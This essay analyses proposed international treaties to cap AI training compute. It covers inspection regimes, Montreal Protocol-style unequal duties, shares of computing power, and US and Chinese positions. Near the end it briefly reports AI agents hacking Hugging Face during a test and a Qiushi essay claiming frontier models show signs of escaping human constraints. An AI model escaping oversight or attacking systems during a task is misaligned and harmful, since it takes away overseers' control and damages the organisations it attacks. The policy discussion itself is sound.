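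Few other countries could put pressure on the United States or China, the leaders in AI. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands probably have the most leverage, because American and Chinese AI companies depend on their chips, memory and chipmaking machines. But all three rely on American protection, so they would find it much easier to cut off China than the United States.

Unequal enforcement is a problem for safety as well as fairness. The United States and China are the countries most likely to build superintelligence, and they would be the hardest to stop under the treaty. Threats of enforcement would work best against countries that are years behind.

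### Inspectors who need no accuser

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose an alternative closer to the chemical model, a new international inspectorate for AI based on the OPCW. The idea came out of a two-day workshop in April 2026, at which about 60 people used a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties.

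The Scher draft's inspection system draws on a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. Under that treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement was equal because each side inspected only the other. The Scher draft keeps the two sets of inspectors but also sends them to every other country, and those countries could not inspect anyone themselves.

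In the database, two-country treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and on an international body's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members use an international body's inspectors 47.4% of the time (consistent with 18 of 38 mechanisms). Andersson Sundén and colleagues call this strong precedent for an international inspectorate, which slightly overstates the case, since more than half of the larger treaties' mechanisms worked some other way. They argue more convincingly that hundreds of countries cannot all inspect one another, and that a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's findings as political. A rival's findings settle little, as Sudan's dispute with Washington shows.

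The proposed inspectorate would run a monitoring network that continuously collected data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, as well as any information that companies volunteered. The network would be modelled on the one used to detect nuclear tests, which has 337 facilities. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres routinely, and make additional visits when a treaty party requested one or the data looked unusual. If the network detected a suspicious pattern of computing, a challenge inspection would begin automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation.

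Automatic inspections are the best idea in the proposal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say challenge inspections go unused because nobody wants to accuse a great power's friend, and automatic inspections would not require an accusation. They would also work against the great powers themselves, since an alarm in Tennessee would bring inspectors just as one in Lagos would, without a council vote.

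Applying the same warning signs to every state might still expose some states more than others. A new data centre drawing 50 megawatts would be conspicuous on Malawi's grid but could easily go unnoticed in Texas. Much of the cloud data would have to come from American companies, and they could withhold some of it. Governments would probably keep their best intelligence to themselves. The inspectorate might therefore see small countries clearly but rely on the leading AI countries for information about their own activity.

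Staffing would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the chemical and nuclear agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors paid at the bottom of the industry's range would cost $50 million a year, more than half of the OPCW's budget. The leading countries could easily afford this, and most of the qualified people live there. An inspectorate that recruited from a wide range of countries, as the OPCW must, would have to train many of its staff. The OPCW also loses experience because it limits inspectors to seven years, though it has recently begun rehiring some of them.

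The proposal doesn't say who would decide which AI abilities are dangerous, a judgement that chemical inspectors seldom have to make. It has no council, voting rule or penalties, and the researchers say that the staffing, the triggers and the terms of access still need working out. These details would matter more than they do for chemical weapons, because AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the CWC's inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. Officials would have to keep rewriting the rules for AI inspections, and whoever rewrote them would decide much of what the treaty required, long after every government had signed it.

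## Ways to even out the effects, and whether the leaders would accept them

A treaty can try to even out its effects by giving states unequal duties. The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has nearly eliminated the gases that destroy the ozone layer. It required rich countries to act first and to help pay for poorer countries to act later, and every country has joined it.

### Ten more years for developing countries

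Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, were the most important of these gases. In 1986 the world consumed about 1.1 million tonnes of them, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, and developed countries consumed about 900,000 tonnes of that. Many people in poorer countries were only beginning to buy refrigerators.

Article 5 of the protocol let a developing country delay each step by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of these gases per person a year. Americans were using more than a kilogram each. Rich countries later brought their own final date forward, which widened the gap to fourteen years.

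| CFC consumption | Developed countries | Developing countries under Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989 | 1999 |
| First large cut | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005 |
| Second large cut | None | 85% by 2007 |
| Complete phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

The delay was not enough for China or India, and both stayed out at first. In 1990 rich governments agreed to set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. It began with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million more if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. For 2024 to 2026, the fund's donors agreed to contribute $965 million.

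India had refused to join the NPT because it divided states into two classes, but it later joined another treaty that did the same in a way that favoured India. It had probably objected less to the division itself than to being in the lower class.

By 2001 world consumption of CFCs had fallen to about 110,000 tonnes, of which developed countries used only 7,000. The later deadline for developing countries caused some problems. China and India expanded their production while they were still allowed to, and smugglers brought CFCs into the United States after its own deadline. Some factories in eastern China were illegally making one of the gases years after the 2010 ban. The ozone layer is recovering anyway, because the damage depends on the total amount released, and the extra years of use by countries that had never used much added fairly little to it.

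The leaders also gave up little. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but CFCs brought in only around 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes.

Climate treaties are a less encouraging precedent. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for rich countries only, and the United States never ratified it. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that the strict, collectively negotiated targets put some countries off. But the US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and it was most worried about China. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has over 190 parties, but it does not oblige them to meet their targets.

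### Letting the leaders stop first

An AI treaty modeled on the Montreal Protocol would apply the cap to the leading states at once and to everyone else some years later. This would address the complaint that latecomers have to stop before they have started. But the leading states would lose much of their lead, since others could catch up during the delay.

A ten-year exemption would be far too long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country would catch up within a couple of years of an American and Chinese halt, so an exempt state could pass the leaders well before its own deadline. The ozone layer tolerated a few tonnes of chemicals produced during such exemptions, but if a single superintelligent model could be catastrophic, the world could not tolerate even a few being built that way.

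The test for who gets extra time would also cause trouble. Suppose states with fewer than one H100-equivalent per thousand people got extra time. The United States and China both have more than that, so both would have to stop immediately. But China has about one for every 800 people, so it would have good reason to ask for a limit of one per 700. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could own 1.4 million chips and still qualify, which is enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in about 17 days. A limit per person made sense for refrigerators, but the danger from AI depends on the total number of chips.

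An American company that could no longer train large models in Texas would also have a reason to build its next data centre in an exempt country. The Montreal fund generally pays only for the locally owned part of a factory, and an AI treaty could likewise reserve the extra time for locally owned clusters. But ownership is easy to disguise, and a poor government might welcome the investment.

A safer version would give latecomers extra time under a ceiling of their own. For example, they could train models with up to 10^25 FLOP for two years while the leaders kept to 10^24. Dozens of models of that size already exist, though better training methods would make the new ones more capable. A country with 1,000 chips could complete one training run of that size in about eight months, while a country with sixteen chips would need forty years. The main beneficiaries would be countries like Germany,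 whose JUPITER supercomputer would need only ten days.

### Lower ceilings for those with more chips

Drafters could instead set a stricter limit for the leaders and leave everyone else at the common cap, because under a single cap the leaders could train thousands of legal models while a small country trains one.

Suppose each state could use no more than 10^25 FLOP a year on all its monitored training runs, which is enough for ten runs at the cap. A country with 260 chips could do about four such runs a year. The United States, with 12.3 million chips, could otherwise do more than 190,000, and using all of its chips it would reach the limit in under half an hour. The rule would be the same for every country, and it would hardly affect most of them.

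Unlike later deadlines, limiting each country to ten training runs a year would strengthen the ban. Researchers find better training methods partly by trying many variations, and ten runs would leave little room for that. Companies could still get around the limit by buying other countries' unused allowances. If the treaty permitted such sales, Malawi would have something valuable to sell, and every run would still have to stay under the cap. But any extra runs the leaders bought would let them do more experiments, which would weaken the limit.

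The United States would strongly object to being allowed the same number of training runs as Luxembourg, on top of the same limit on their size. Japan resented a much milder inequality in the Washington Naval Treaty. An allowance that rose with population would suit India and China better, but it would be no easier to persuade the United States to accept it.

### Opening up the largest models

The leaders' existing models are another source of inequality. Placing them in supervised storage would not remove it, since nobody can prove that a stored copy is the only one. A treaty could instead require owners to publish the weights of every model above the cap.

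Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so publishing the closed models on the day the cap began would give everyone roughly what they would have had within a year without a treaty. It would also remove much of the incentive to rush through one last enormous training run, because the company that did so would have to give the result away.

Publishing these models would cost the leaders heavily, since their companies sell access to them. It would also be dangerous, because some closed models are good at breaking into computers, the companies may have stronger ones they have never released, and nobody can recall a published file. Without a treaty, defenders would have some months with the new models before attackers got the equivalent.

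As a middle course, an international body could run the stored models and give every party the same access, with the same filters against misuse. The original owner might still have a secret copy, but a hospital in Ghana could use the same model as one in Boston. A leader might prefer to offer other states access to its own products as a substitute for domestic capability, but those states would have nothing if the leader cut them off.

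In September, French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build a leading open model, according to iNews24's *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (2026). A cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid that model. If the leaders kept their closed models and the treaty blocked a shared alternative, France would have good grounds to call the treaty ladder-pulling.

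### Shares of computing power

None of these remedies would redistribute any chips, but a treaty could guarantee other countries a share of the world's computing capacity. Five percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford's estimate is 855,000. Split among 150 countries, that would be about 5,700 each, slightly more than Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has.

At 2025 prices these chips would cost about $27 billion. That is less than 3% of a year's spending on AI infrastructure, but far more than rich countries have been willing to pay to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol fund's three-year budget of $965 million would buy about 31,000 H100s.

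Handing the chips over would make the ban harder to enforce, because inspectors would have 150 more places to watch. Guaranteed computing time in buildings that inspectors already monitor would avoid this. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar incentive to join, in which members could have access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Their staged plan also includes pooled resources, so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for fully independent programmes. They do not say how large each country's share would be.

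The owner could still turn off the computers. Scher and colleagues mention, without adopting them, some measures to make withdrawal harder that might help. The United States and China could install kill-switches in each other's clusters, or put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement. They had security in mind, but the second idea would also give the host countries leverage. Uruguay, which could not stop a training run in Tennessee, could close a data centre in Montevideo. However, the leaders would probably choose hosts that were unlikely to use this leverage.

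### Votes and expiry dates

Elected seats would give latecomers a say in how officials apply the rules. The Montreal Protocol goes further by giving developing countries a say in the rules themselves. If its parties can't agree on tightening the timetable for a gas it already covers, they can tighten it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds even those who voted against it. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the protocol's fund under a similar voting rule.

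A double majority would let latecomers block a tighter cap that mainly affected them, and the leaders block a looser one. With only two leaders, though, each would still have a veto, because a majority of two is two. If the leading group also included, say, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and France, the other six could outvote the United States. That would be fairer, but the United States might well refuse to join.

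Lewis thinks every additional participant makes agreement harder, so he would not begin at the UN. He still expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want to be involved. A compromise might be to let the two leaders negotiate first and add voting members later, as long as the treaty set a fixed timetable for adding them from the start.

An expiry date may not protect latecomers from a temporary freeze that becomes permanent. The NPT required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and they made it permanent. Arab states gave up their best bargaining chip, their say over the extension, in return for a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a goal that still has not been met.

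For AI, a fixed expiry date could easily favour the leaders. A company that had kept its chips could prepare in advance and train a far larger model within weeks of that date. Everyone would know the date beforehand, so a new race would also start then. Scher and colleagues, whose draft has no expiry date, think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

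It provides for a review conference every three years, to which all parties would be invited, but the conference could not change anything by itself. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the council is "not obligated to adopt them", and an amendment takes effect when the United States and China agree.

It would be better to put the expiry date on the leaders' privileges. The cap could continue indefinitely, while the council's exclusive membership would lapse after six years unless most of the other parties renewed it. Latecomers would then have bargaining power at each review, and nobody could use the expiry date to restart large training runs.

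### What Washington says

The Trump administration is far from accepting any of this. In September the president told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. He said he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution.

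He has been a little more flexible with China. The same month, he and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The next day he said they had agreed to do some "joint guardrails", as quoted in jacquesthibs' *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

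Human control over the use of weapons is useful, and so is a channel for talking about safety, but neither limits how large a model anyone may train. The United States was meanwhile imposing new curbs on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed among the strains on the two countries' improved relations.

Washington's dealings with everyone else are more informative about the remedies. On 12 June the administration moved to bar people outside the United States from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month, but Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the ban had proved that the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies.

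On 16 July the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sent American diplomats a cable telling them how to respond. According to ARY News' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, they were to counter arguments for "AI sovereignty", the idea that a country should control the AI it depends on. They were also to promote American products as the best available and describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources. The cable promised that American companies could build large, independent AI infrastructure for other countries: "They build it. It's yours."

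That promise leaves some room for shares of computing power. An administration that wants American companies to sell data centres abroad might accept a treaty that paid them to do it. It would be much less likely to accept one that made them publish their models or helped other countries build competing ones. By the end of November, International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) reported new instructions from Rubio to challenge foreign rules that could cost American technology companies contracts.

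### What Beijing says

China talks much more about fairness. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia. Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to developing countries' demands for a greater say in the rules. He also promised them 5,000 training places over five years, a small number for countries with most of the world's population. Hajdari noted that the United States, Britain and the EU were not members and that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down.

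Chinese officials take the dangers seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers had warned about. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, pointed to a government safety framework that warns that AI development could become self-accelerating.

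The strongest warning came in November from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop its own goals during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language the strongest on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

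Much of it was about inequality. It cited World Bank figures indicating that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the venture capital, and it criticized "individual countries" for imposing repeated rounds of export controls. A companion piece on *Qiushi*'s website proposed computing support and training for developing countries, to avoid creating "a new historical injustice". It also called for rules that respect each country's stage of development instead of imposing a single regulatory template.

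This closely resembles Chang's objection to global standards, and it fits badly with one cap for everyone. It would fit a Montreal-style treaty better, but then much would depend on which group China was placed in. The Montreal Protocol still treats China as a developing country. An AI treaty that did so would give extra time to the only serious rival of the United States, and the Senate would probably respond as it did to Kyoto. If China joined the leaders' group instead, it would have to stop first and pay, and the *Qiushi* pieces contain no offer to do that.

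They do call for red lines that nobody may cross, but they would begin with climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which are far less sensitive than a limit on training.

### The other countries at the UN

In September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, Aguirre (2026) reported in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing". He also said the countries with the technology should bear greater responsibility, which is the principle behind unequal duties, but he did not propose a timetable or a fund.

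The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better incident reporting. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, went much further and called on every country to license AI companies, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities (including AI that improves itself), and bar from its market any company that could not meet basic safety requirements.

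A latecomer could act on the last demand without a treaty. India has no frontier company to restrain, but it has many customers. If enough countries with large markets refused a company's products, the company might accept limits that its own government would never impose. Washington would probably fight hard against this, given Rubio's instructions to challenge rules that shut out American companies. A small country acting alone would have little chance of success.

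### Would fear of losing control be enough?

Scher and colleagues concede that there "is not yet political will" for their agreement, and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. This is still true more than a year later.

Sceptics think it will remain true. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that a pause asks states to restrain a technology they associate with survival, influence and military advantage, when they cannot verify that rivals are doing the same. He notes that American chip controls did not stop China, where Huawei was soon selling phones with advanced Chinese-made chips. That example is weaker than it looks, since Huawei is still far behind Nvidia in AI chips. His point about verification is stronger, because even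 a willing government could not prove that it had deleted a model.

Amir would settle for limits that each country has reason to keep whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force and hotlines for crises. The agreements between Trump and Xi are roughly of this kind, so he has been right so far about what the leaders will accept. But such limits leave the distribution of AI power as it is.

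In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) object to binding the United States at all. They think its lead is essential to its security, that authoritarian governments would cheat, and that other countries would use any limit on American companies to catch up or race ahead. The last objection is fairly weak against an equal and well-verified cap, since everyone else would have to stop as well. But it would be correct about a treaty that let other countries stop later, because the delay is meant to let them catch up. So the remedies that would do most to win over latecomers would also give American opponents of a treaty their best arguments.

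Advocates answer that leaders have misjudged their own interests. If uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, winning the race to build it is worth nothing, and a government that understood this could want a halt without being generous or trusting. Scher and colleagues expect political will to follow once leaders understand the danger. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while each still wanted to defeat the other, and governments gave up poison gas partly because they feared its spread more than they valued having it.

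Scher and colleagues also suggest working up to a cap in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs before adopting a cap. The new safety channel looks like a small part of the second stage. Most other countries would join later, using reporting formats that Washington and Beijing had already tested, so any country that wanted a fund or a vote would have to ask for it before the two had settled the terms.

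Fear could bring a ban closer, and events in 2026 have given people reason to be afraid. In the summer AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI, and a UN scientific panel cited the incident when it warned that safeguards were "unravelling". But when the American government became frightened of what Mythos could do, it first tried to keep foreigners away from the model. A frightened leading country might agree to stop training but be even less willing to publish its models or ship chips abroad. Latecomers would have a better chance of getting remedies that don't spread the technology, such as money, votes on the council and a limit on the leaders' total training.
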